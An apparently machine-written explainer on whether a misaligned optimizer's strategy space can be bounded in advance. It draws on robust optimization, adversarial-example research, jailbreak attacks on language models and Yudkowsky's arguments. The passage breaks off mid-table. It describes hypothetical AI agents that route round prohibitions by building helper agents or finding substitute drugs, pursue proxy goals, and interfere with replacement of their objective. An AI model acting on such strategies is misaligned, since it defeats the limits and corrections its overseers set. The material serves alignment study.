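# Can a misaligned optimizer's search space be bounded in advance?

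## What do "optimizer", "search space" and "bound" mean here?

An optimizer is a process that selects among options by how well they score on some objective. Examples include route planners, chess programs, natural selection and the algorithms that train neural networks. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, deals largely with optimizers whose objective is wrong in some way. Engineers in older fields protect a structure against a written set of cases, such as every wind up to a certain speed. In robust optimization, such a set is called an uncertainty set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody can write one for a capable optimizer with the wrong objective, because it may find courses of action its designers never considered. Critics reply that finite computing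 power, limited ability and the training process keep any real system within bounds.

### A route planner in a fire

In December 2017 the Skirball Fire shut the 405 freeway in Los Angeles, and the police told drivers near the fire not to rely on navigation apps. Officials said some drivers had followed their apps into burning neighborhoods under evacuation orders, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). The apps score routes on variables such as speed, distance and traffic. KPCC suggests they may have sent drivers toward the flames because the roads there were empty and therefore looked fast, and because nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone.

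The route-finding algorithm is the optimizer here, and its objective is the score, roughly "a short trip". Its strategy space, which computer scientists usually call the "search space", is every course of action it could select, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Here that means every route through the road network, including thousands that no employee ever looked at. An optimizer is misaligned when the options that score best on its objective include ones its designers would reject. A drive through a burning canyon is such an option, and if KPCC's explanation is right, the algorithm worked as written.

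A spokeswoman for Waze, one of the apps, said the company had marked about 150 road segments as closed but had trouble keeping up with the fire (Carrier Management, 2017). Each closure is a patch that removes an option somebody already knows to be bad but leaves the objective unchanged. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that, a few months later, residents of one of the steepest streets in the Los Angeles area blamed the same kind of app for a rise in crashes. This is the residents' account, not a measurement, but if they are right, the score again left out a feature of the road that matters to drivers, in this case its steepness.

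### How narrow a definition?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines "optimizer" more strictly, as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer by this definition because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap.

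In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objected that this definition covers only processes that compare candidates and leaves out controllers such as thermostats, which adjust their actions as they go and need not represent their objective anywhere. He wants to keep both senses of the word. Selection is the natural starting point for a question about bounds, because a selecting process has a definite set of options that one could try to bound.

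The wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, measures the amount of selection in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one over the probability that a random try would do at least as well. If one random try in a million would do at least as well, the result represents about 19.9 bits of optimization.

### Training searches over parameters, planning searches over actions

"The AI's search" can refer to two different searches, and arguments about limits go wrong when people confuse the two.

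AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, contains both in plain view. During training, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a neural network, written θ, so as to shrink a measure of error. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the measure as

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

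where z is the result of a game, v the network's prediction of that result, p the network's probabilities for each move and π the probabilities that came out of a deeper look at the position. The last term discourages large parameters. The options in this search are settings of θ, and the program went through 700,000 steps of it, starting from random values.

The deeper look is a separate search, whose options are moves in a game. At each turn AlphaZero plays out simulated continuations and favors moves that lead to positions the network rates highly. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion program it played, and lost none of their 100 games. The network directed AlphaZero's smaller search to the lines worth examining. So the number of options a system examines is a poor guide to how good its choice will be.

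DeepMind's engineers put the move search there by hand. Hubinger and colleagues were worried that training could produce a searcher that nobody designed. They call the training process the base optimizer, and they call the network it produces a mesa-optimizer if that network itself runs a search. The mesa-optimizer's objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. In their toy example, a designer rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently pursue the red objects instead.

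At least one network has learned to search without a built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets in which a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's internal activations, which way a box would next leave each square. The readings joined up into paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, they showed the network planning an obvious route, dropping it as infeasible and planning a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the network's behavior changed to match. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because altering a plan that merely accompanied the behavior would have had no such effect.

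The evidence is more uneven for language models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the look-ahead found in game-playing networks as task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), where a language model internally stores a plan for later text seems to depend on its scale and architecture, even among models that carry plenty of plan-like information. Neither finding covers the text a language model writes before it answers, where it can also search. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself in its written reasoning.

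A limit on the training search does not limit the trained system's own search, or vice versa. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, which is an exact bound on its training, but you can't predict its twelfth move in a game from that number.

### The security mindset

Yudkowsky borrows his way of thinking about limits from computer security. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the standard description of it in *The Security Mindset* (2008), which begins with an ant farm that came without ants, only a card to mail in with an address. His friend was surprised that a company would mail ants to a customer, while Schneier noticed that it would mail live ants to anyone he named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how things "can be made to fail".

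In a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky distinguished two forms of this habit. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. For example, a programmer worries that a thief will read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The thief can then look for the key. She could encrypt the key as well, and hide seven keys in seven places, but a thief who has found a way to read the disk directly probably gets all seven. Her design still relies on the assumption that nobody can read certain files.

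The deeper skill is to remove the assumption. Instead of the password, the system stores a one-way hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The system can still check what a user types, but a thief who reads the whole file gets nothing it will accept as a password. Yudkowsky still wants the file protected in case the hash turns out to be weak.

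He applies the same test to AI. Someone once told him that a system left running overnight was unlikely to improve itself very fast. He answered that a designer should not have to guess the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the progress. The design would then be safe at any speed, provided the measuring worked.

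One reader, who had just taken a computer security course, replied under the dialogue that the two skills probably lie on a continuum, and that most organizations get hacked because they lack even the ordinary skill. The second claim may well be true, but a list of blocked attacks still covers only the attacks its author imagined.

### One kilobyte

Yudkowsky uses a program that accepts one kilobyte of input to explain why a programmer's imagination can fall short even when the programmer also tests the system heavily. One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. He supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something harmful that its designer never intended, and that a computer feeds it a billion inputs a second.

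The program has 10¹⁰⁰ harmful inputs, but they make up only one in every 10²³⁰⁰ inputs. If inputs arrive at random, the average wait for a harmful one is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is only around 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so random testing would almost certainly never find one.

A search that gets feedback on its inputs can find a harmful one far faster than random guessing. In the measure above, landing on a harmful input takes about 7,640 bits of optimization. Suppose the failure requires 955 of the input's bytes to have exact values (955 × 8 = 7,640). Guessing them all at once will never work. But if the program gives some sign each time one more byte is right, perhaps a slightly longer delay before the error message, a searcher can find the bytes one by one with at most 256 tries each. That makes fewer than 245,000 tries, which would take about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion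 tries a second. An attacker who can read the code may need only one try.

Without the telltale delay or any understanding of the code, the searcher can only guess. So the example shows that success on random inputs is no evidence of safety against selected ones, but not that every optimizer will find the vulnerability. Yudkowsky says only that an adversary "may be able to" find it.

Yudkowsky writes that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". If a program had no harmful inputs, even a cleverer opponent could not harm it. In the Los Angeles fire, apps directed drivers toward the flames although nobody wanted that outcome. The apps favored empty roads, and some roads were empty because of the fire. But the attacker on the kilobyte program selects for harm directly, while a misaligned optimizer selects for its score and does harm only where high scores and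 harm go together. Yudkowsky's wider argument therefore needs a further premise about how often they do. Alignment writers have named two ways this can happen. In edge instantiation, the top-scoring option is an extreme case. In the nearest unblocked strategy, an optimizer whose first choice is prohibited turns to a close substitute.

### Bounds that exist and bounds that help

Every search described so far has a bound. The kilobyte program's input must be one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and every route must stay on the road network. These bounds are known in advance, but they are useless for safety because the strings include all the harmful ones and the network includes the burning streets. An informative bound is a limit known in advance that is tight enough to exclude the outcomes one wants to avoid. The same bound can therefore be informative about one worry and not another. The rules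 of chess are an informative bound if the worry is that AlphaZero will do something other than play chess, but not if the worry is that it will win.

Yudkowsky's dialogue gives a small informative bound as an exercise in writing down what one's confidence rests on. It replaces the hope that nobody can guess the password with two claims that someone could check: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If that entropy means 2⁵⁰ equally likely passwords, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, then a trillion guesses have less than a one in a thousand chance of success. The limit of a trillion follows from three other limits. The system refuses attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts under a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once, which together allow just under 8 × 10¹¹ tries. The bound holds for every guessing strategy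 without anyone having to list them, but it doesn't cover other attacks, such as watching the user type the password.

Yudkowsky would like something of the same form for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth or more. Instead of saying "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone", a designer would claim that gradient descent on a given loss function only ever reaches parameter settings within a certain region, and that no setting in that region yields a system that works out how to kill its programmers. The claim is about the training search and is meant to rule out a dangerous search over plans. He offers it as a sketch, concedes that its wording still relies on what the designer wants, and doesn't specify a region.

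The question is whether anyone can state, before a capable and possibly misaligned optimizer runs, a limit on the strategies it will select from that is tight enough to exclude the ones its designers would reject. The pessimist claims that no such bound can be written, which is harder to prove because a single bound that held would refute it, but the optimist still has to produce one before the system runs.

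## How does a stated uncertainty set give a guarantee?

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for decisions that people must make before the facts are in. The planner writes down every case the plan has to survive, then looks for the cheapest plan that survives them all. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, state the general problem as

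minimize f₀(x)
subject to fᵢ(x, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every uᵢ in Uᵢ, i = 1, …, m

where x is the decision, f₀(x) is its cost, and each fᵢ is a requirement, which the decision meets if fᵢ comes out at zero or below. The uᵢ are facts the planner doesn't know yet, and Uᵢ is the uncertainty set they may come from. The guarantee comes from the words "for every". A plan that fails in a single case out of billions in the set does not count as a solution, however unlikely that case is.

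### A beam with a margin

Suppose a beam can carry 100 kg and a builder wants to load it with as much of some material as possible. Each unit of the material weighs 10 kg, give or take 2. If the builder loads x units and each weighs u kg, then ux ≤ 100 must hold for every u between 8 and 12. There are infinitely many such values, but the builder only needs to check 12, because a load that is safe at 12 kg a unit is safe at any lighter weight. So 12x ≤ 100, and the builder can load at most 8.33 units. If each unit weighed exactly 10 kg, the beam could hold 10, so allowing for the uncertainty reduces the maximum load by 1.67 units.

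Nobody has to test the beam at 8.1 kg, 8.2 kg and so on. One inequality covers the whole range.

Suppose the material really weighs 13 kg a unit. The beam is then carrying 108 kg, and it would be carrying 104 kg even if the builder had rounded down to 8 whole units. The calculation was correct, but 13 was not in the set, so the guarantee did not apply. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists this among the field's basic assumptions, which it takes from a 2009 textbook: the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the real data lie inside the set specified beforehand. The user supplies that set, U, and a proof that a plan is safe throughout U does not show that the real data will lie inside it.

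A value outside the set doesn't always cause failure. For example, a weight of 7 kg is outside it, but the beam is fine. Gorissen and colleagues warn that people who forget this can end up with far more protection than they intended. In their example, ten unknown quantities vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. A ball that contains the true values only half the time has a radius of about 3.06. But a linear requirement that holds everywhere in the ball holds about 99.9 percent of the time, because most values outside the ball also satisfy it. (They print a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, apparently because they used the squared radius, 9.3, instead of the radius.) That extra protection depends on the values varying at random. If something selects the values, it may well select ones that violate the requirement.

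### What a larger set costs

With several unknowns, the planner also has to choose the shape of the set. A box lets each unknown range over its own interval regardless of the others, so it includes the corner where everything is at its worst at once. An ellipsoid cuts those corners off. For a linear requirement, Gorissen and colleagues give the two conditions as

box: aᵀx + ‖Pᵀx‖₁ ≤ d
ellipsoid: aᵀx + ‖Pᵀx‖₂ ≤ d

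where a holds the expected loads, P holds how far each can stray, and d is the capacity. The middle term is the safety margin. The box version adds up the possible errors in full, and the ellipsoid version takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never larger.

Suppose the builder loads equal amounts of two materials, A and B, each weighing 10 kg a unit, give or take 2. The box allows 8.33 units in total, as before, while the ellipsoid allows about 8.76 because it leaves out the corner where both materials weigh 12 kg a unit. If both do weigh that much, the builder who used the ellipsoid has put 105 kg on the beam.

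Every case added to U is one more requirement, so adding cases can never improve the best plan. With a margin of 5 kg instead of 2, the beam holds 6.67 units. If the builder requires safety at any weight, the only safe load is zero. Bertsimas and colleagues call the size of the set a "budget of uncertainty", which the planner chooses to trade performance against protection.

A guarantee can require only a small loss in performance. The paper tested three kinds of set on a portfolio of ten assets, using 300 past monthly returns, and compared them with an exact method that assumes future returns follow the same distribution as past ones. Two of the sets came close to the exact method, whose probability of a loss was at most 2 to 3 percent lower. The third seemed to give up more performance than necessary. But when each past return was randomly altered by up to 1 percent, the exact method's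 probability of a loss rose by as much as 5 to 6 percent, while the third set's results hardly changed. This was a single random trial, though the paper describes it as typical.

An ellipsoid can also give a probabilistic guarantee. If the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average, a linear requirement that holds throughout an ellipsoid of radius Ω fails with probability at most e^(−Ω²/2), or about 1.1 percent for Ω = 3. Independence is the assumption to check. It is reasonable for two materials from unrelated suppliers, but not if an opponent chooses both weights, or if both depend on a common cause, as the empty roads and the danger did in the Skirball Fire.

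### Finding the worst case

The worst case for the beam is obvious, but in many problems it isn't. Sometimes a mathematician can rewrite the infinitely many constraints as a few equivalent ones. Where that fails, Gorissen and colleagues recommend a loop that they call the adversarial approach:

1. Start with a short list of cases from U, perhaps only the expected one.
2. Find the best plan for the cases on the list.
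3. Search U for the case that violates this plan the most.
4. If no case in U violates it, stop. Otherwise add the case to the list and go back to step 2.

The table below shows the loop applied to materials A and B, with the box as U. When several plans tie for best, it lists one of them.

| Round | Case added to the list (kg per unit of A, B) | Best plan for the list | Worst case in U for that plan | Load in that case |
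|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 10 units of A | 12, 10 | 120 kg |
| 2 | 12, 10 | 10 units of B | 10, 12 | 120 kg |
| 3 | 10, 12 | 4.55 units of each | 12, 12 | 109 kg |
| 4 | 12, 12 | 4.17 units of each | 12, 12 | 100 kg |

By round 3, the plan is safe in every case listed so far but is still unsafe in some others. It is guaranteed safe only in round 4, when a search of all of U finds nothing over 100 kg.

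So the loop needs a set that stays fixed and a way to search it. The search is easy for the box, where the worst case puts each weight at its upper limit, but it can be very hard for other sets. Bertsimas and colleagues report that for quadratic requirements and a set formed by the overlap of several ellipsoids, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every instance. A search that covers only part of U can find a violation, but if it finds none, the rest of U may still contain one. Planners who know the probabilities can instead draw cases from U at random, and with enough draws they get an accurate approximation. But this protects them against random cases, and as the kilobyte program showed, it gives little protection against selected cases.

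The loop will also never propose 13 kg, because it searches only U. Waze's road closures during the fire resembled the loop without step 3. The company had no written set of dangers to search, so it could never reach a round in which the search found nothing. Anyone who patches an AI's objective after each failure has the same problem.

### Small changes to images

Machine learning researchers took up the same idea around 2014, after finding that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A typical rule lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) gives this rule as an example of how simple the early problems were. The allowed changes form a box in the sense above, with one interval for each pixel.

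Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case as

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

where x is the original image, C(x) is the set of permitted alterations, f is the model and d measures how much its output changes. Every successful attack shows that δ* is at least so large, and a mathematical certificate shows that it is at most so large. The gap between the two was often wide. Researchers who could not break their own defense tended to report it as robust, and later attacks showed that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than their inventors had claimed. That count comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

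Their main complaint, however, was that the field was defending the wrong set. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and the papers they surveyed had seldom based theirs on a real attacker. A popular example was someone who makes a self-driving car crash by subtly altering a stop sign. Such a person could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and neither result is a small change to the pixels. Nor does distance in pixels match what people notice: shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. They proposed five "action spaces", from the tightest to the loosest:

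- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways no person could detect. They could not find a real system whose attackers would have to obey this rule.
- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers won't mind.
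- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may build any input that seems genuine to a person, such as a voicemail that also gives orders to a voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input. The attacker may build anything that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to work.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may present anything at all, like a thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone.

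Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defense at the time for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. They changed only the background pixels, but by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the defense failed on every image. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture in a random direction, fooled the classifier in a median of six tries and required no knowledge of how it worked.

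Like the 13 kg load, large changes to the background were outside the stated set, so the experiment doesn't refute anything the designers promised. It does show that a result for one set can tell you little about a neighboring set that matters more.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others in a section of the same paper. They held that a classifier with errors in a larger share of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that the share is mostly irrelevant, and that vulnerability depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. He also thought that assuming an attacker is always present is as unrealistic as assuming one never is. In a comparison he cites, one defense was worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers made up at least 7.1 percent of the traffic. Weighing a defense by how often attacks occur is sensible when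 attackers come and go, but it helps less with a misaligned optimizer inside the system, which runs whenever the system does.

The looser action spaces are more realistic but harder to use. A computer can search the images within 0.3 of an original, though imperfectly. "Any picture that is still clearly a 7" describes the attacker's options better, but nobody has a formula for it, so step 3 of the loop has no defined set to search.

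### When the attacker can type anything

In a position paper first circulated in 2025, Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, it made sense to limit how much an attacker could change the picture, because the right answer depended on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so the replacement is not an attack. A language model, however, should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types, so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its safeguards should block, has no original input to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker type anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Schwinn and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions independently,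 summarize the limits on attacks against language models as "No constraints", though they would also count an attacker's computing effort as a possible limit.

The set of everything a user can type can still be specified. If the model has a maximum input length, the set is even finite, as it was for the kilobyte program. Guaranteeing that the model is safe on every input in the set is harder. Text is discrete, so the methods that search pixel changes work badly on it, and Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which people found better attacks than automated methods did. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so the requirement can't be stated precisely, and many researchers use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. A model could easily be safe against every input by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

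The paper also considers several objections to its position. Researchers could set artificial limits for language models too, such as prefixes of a fixed length, but by not doing so they have at least taken on the real problem. "Never produce this" may also be a simpler goal than "classify every image correctly", although an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. Newer models also seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack but see little improvement in the worst case. A robust guarantee must cover the worst case, so on their account the field has made models safer but has not come much closer to a guarantee.

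### Sets of possible preferences

Some alignment researchers apply the same mathematics to uncertainty about what people prefer. Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The resulting estimate of people's preferences may be wrong because the sample is small, annotators disagree, and users may differ from annotators. In two papers from 2026, researchers define a set around the estimate and train the model for the worst case inside it. Such sets of probabilities are often called "ambiguity sets".

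Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a box. If the estimate is that 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the radius ρ is 0.075, then the true figure may be anywhere from 52.5 to 67.5 percent, and likewise for every other pair. They prove that the worst case over this set equals

ordinary loss + ρβR(θ)

where the loss measures how badly the model fits the comparisons, β is a fixed constant, and R(θ) measures how strongly the trained model favors some answers over others in comparison with the model it started from. As with the beam, the set turns into a safety margin whose size grows with the radius.

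In a small experiment with 12 candidate answers per prompt, Li and colleagues built the error into the preferences themselves. The margin cut R from 0.4928 to 0.0025 and the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but it raised the loss under the true preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931, which they call a slight sacrifice. A loss of 0.6931 is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that has learned nothing from the comparisons. This loss and the near-zero R suggest that the robust model was safe from bad preference data mainly because it had hardly moved from its starting point.

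The set in Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, is closer to an ellipsoid, because all the comparisons share one budget. If p*ᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that people prefer answer i to answer j, the set contains all the preferences p for which

Σ [pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/p*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log((1 − pᵢⱼ)/(1 − p*ᵢⱼ))] ≤ ρ

The sum is a KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution departs from another. The model then has to do well against the strongest rival and the least favorable preferences in the set at the same time. If the set contains the true preferences, the result is a lower bound on how often people would prefer the model's answers to a rival's.

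Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues again show the drawback of a large set. In 60 artificial games with three answers each, training with a given radius improved the worst case at that radius in every game. But a model trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary method in all 60 when the evaluation allowed preferences to stray by only 0.05. In a more realistic test, language models from other developers judged summaries by their own preferences. They chose the robust model's summaries 58 to 73 percent of the time in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. Ahmed and colleagues state that these experiments "verify no guarantee". Their theorems cover a finite list of answers to each prompt, and they trained the language models with an approximation of the method.

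In both papers, the mathematics alone doesn't determine how large the set should be. Ahmed and colleagues leave the radius to experts or users, and note that statistics can suggest one that covers the noise in a finite sample. That radius would not cover a bias that all the annotators share. Li and colleagues say that the true error is unknown in practice, so they treat the radius as a setting to tune. The uncertainty in both papers concerns the people who judge the answers, so a set could contain every possible judge and still put no limit on the answers a model produces.

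## Why might no such set be writable for a misaligned optimizer?

The builder of the beam could write down every weight the material might have. With a misaligned optimizer, the unknown is the strategy it will select, so its designers would have to write down a set of strategies that includes that one, and do it before the system runs. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for doubting that they can in a dialogue, several wiki pages and a long list of dangers. Put together, they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

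1. The system selects among options by their consequences.
2. Its objective omits something that people value.
3. It acts in a rich domain, one too large and irregular for people to search fully or to place firm limits on what can be achieved in it.
4. It can find options that its designers cannot.
5. Therefore its designers cannot trust any list they write to contain the option it will select.

The system compares outcomes by a score that leaves out part of what makes them good or bad, so the best-scoring option may be one the designers would reject (premises 1 and 2). Prohibiting that option isn't enough, because whatever made it score well may make a similar one score almost as well (premise 1). The designers can't describe all the similar options in advance because the domain is rich (premise 3), and they can't look through the options themselves to spot the dangerous ones (premise 4).

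The conclusion is about whether a list can be trusted, so it is weaker than a proof that no adequate list exists. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't consider any of the difficulties impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The problem, in his view, is that nobody has the textbook and a serious enough mistake leaves no chance to try again.

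### Filling a cauldron

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky borrows an example from the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop, but the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

Suppose the designer then forbids the agent from moving more than 50 kg of material. The agent builds other agents within the limit, and they build more agents and flood the workplace anyway.

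A more promising idea is to cap the score. The agent gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the agent can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, since a machine might break or somebody might remove some water. It therefore selects the plan with the highest expected score, which here is simply the probability of success. In Yudkowsky's numbers, an ordinary plan succeeds with probability 99.9 percent, and a crowd of helpers who fill the cauldron again and again raise this to 99.99 percent:

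four buckets: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999
flooding: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9999

Flooding wins by only 0.0009, but that is enough because nothing in the objective counts against a flooded room. If the objective subtracted even 0.001 for a flood, the agent would choose the four buckets. So the cap fails because the objective omits something people care about, which is premise 2. Adding the flood to the objective would fix this case, but the agent might then gain its extra fraction of a percent in some other way, perhaps by locking everyone out of the room.

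The designer could also tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 instead of maximizing the score. Such an agent is called a satisficer. Using four buckets meets that threshold, but so does flooding, so some other part of the system has to choose between them. Yudkowsky points out that this part may itself be an optimizer. For example, the component that proposes plans might favor those that take up the least disk space, and the flooding plan might be shorter. The agent could also build a second agent that does maximize, since that would meet the threshold too.

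The case against the satisficer is weaker than the case against the cap, because flooding scores highest under the cap, while the satisficer's rule only permits it. Whether a satisficer floods the room depends on how it comes up with plans. If most of the plans it considers resemble what a person would do, it will usually carry four buckets. Yudkowsky shows that a "good enough" rule can fail, but not that it would often fail.

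In all these cases, the best-scoring solution is an extreme one that the designers did not intend, a pattern he calls edge instantiation. He calls it a hypothesis and claims that it resists simple patches, not that it is unsolvable. The hypothesis also assumes that a capable system won't care what people meant by an instruction unless somebody builds it to, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. If those values were simple, a designer could put all of them in the score, and the most extreme solution would also be the best one.

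### What the objective leaves out

In an older example on Yudkowsky's page, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI would fill space with molecular smiley faces, because it could fit in the most smiles by making each one tiny. The score depends on the number of smiles and not on their size, so the AI makes them as small as it can.

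Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If n variables describe an outcome and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a disaster if people care about one of them. This happens because, if the measured and unmeasured variables need the same material, time or money, taking some from an unmeasured one raises the score, and the objective doesn't penalize taking more.

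Russell qualified his claim with "often", and the LessWrong post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether it holds when a system only has to set the measured variables to plausible values instead of pushing them as high as possible. As the post's title suggests, keeping a result steady can also be dangerous. According to a remark on the same page, almost any goal involves some effort to keep results steady, because a rival AI, company or country might interfere. The agent with the capped score had the same problem, since it still sought more certainty even though it did not seek more water.

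Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim. In their model, L attributes describe the world, and a robot changes it on behalf of a person. They assume the following:

- The person's utility U rises with every attribute.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the robot can't keep increasing one without eventually reducing another.
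- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is less than L.
- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually gets as close as possible to its highest score.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. If an ignored attribute were above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using what this frees up to raise an attribute that counts, so the state would not be final.

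The floor may be tolerable, however. In one example, the designers of a video site care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If none of the four can fall below zero, the best state for people has 5 of each, a total of 20. A robot that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, a total of 14.1, so the loss is limited to about 5.9.

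The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, complete optimization will take people below u if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and doesn't extend to infinity). Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

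A case with two attributes shows what the condition demands. The robot counts x and ignores y, both start at zero, and x + y can't exceed zero. Suppose the utility is

U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ

so that people care more about each attribute the less of it they have. It starts at −2. If the floor for y is −3, the robot ends at x = 3 and y = −3, where the utility is about −20. If the floor is −5, it is about −148. Now suppose the utility is simply x + y. The robot makes the same trades, but each unit of x exactly makes up for the lost unit of y, so the utility stays at zero however low the floor is. The second case violates the condition because the states with x + y = 0 go on forever. So the theorem requires that people can't be fully compensated for the loss of one thing by more of another. This seems true of many things people value: no amount of entertainment makes up for having nothing to eat.

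The theorem covers only complete optimization. In the video example, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person gains if the robot leaves the ignored attributes exactly as it found them, or if the person regularly replaces the objective with one that covers whatever currently matters most. Replacing the objective works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts, and doesn't interfere with the replacement. If the robot can waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once.

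The theorem supports the step from premises 1 and 2 to a bad outcome, but has no bearing on premises 3 and 4. Its robot leaves people worse off without doing anything surprising, since it only moves along a constraint that a mathematician wrote down.

### The happiness drugs

Premise 3 applies once the designers start prohibiting things. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky developed many of these ideas, describes programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers make it more capable. The table below shows what happens next.

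| The AI's new plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Subtract 100 points if the AI gives people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalize every drug on the official list |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | Penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Penalize machines that do this too |
| Pay people to give others heroin | Penalize all involuntary use of such drugs, apart from legitimate psychiatric care |
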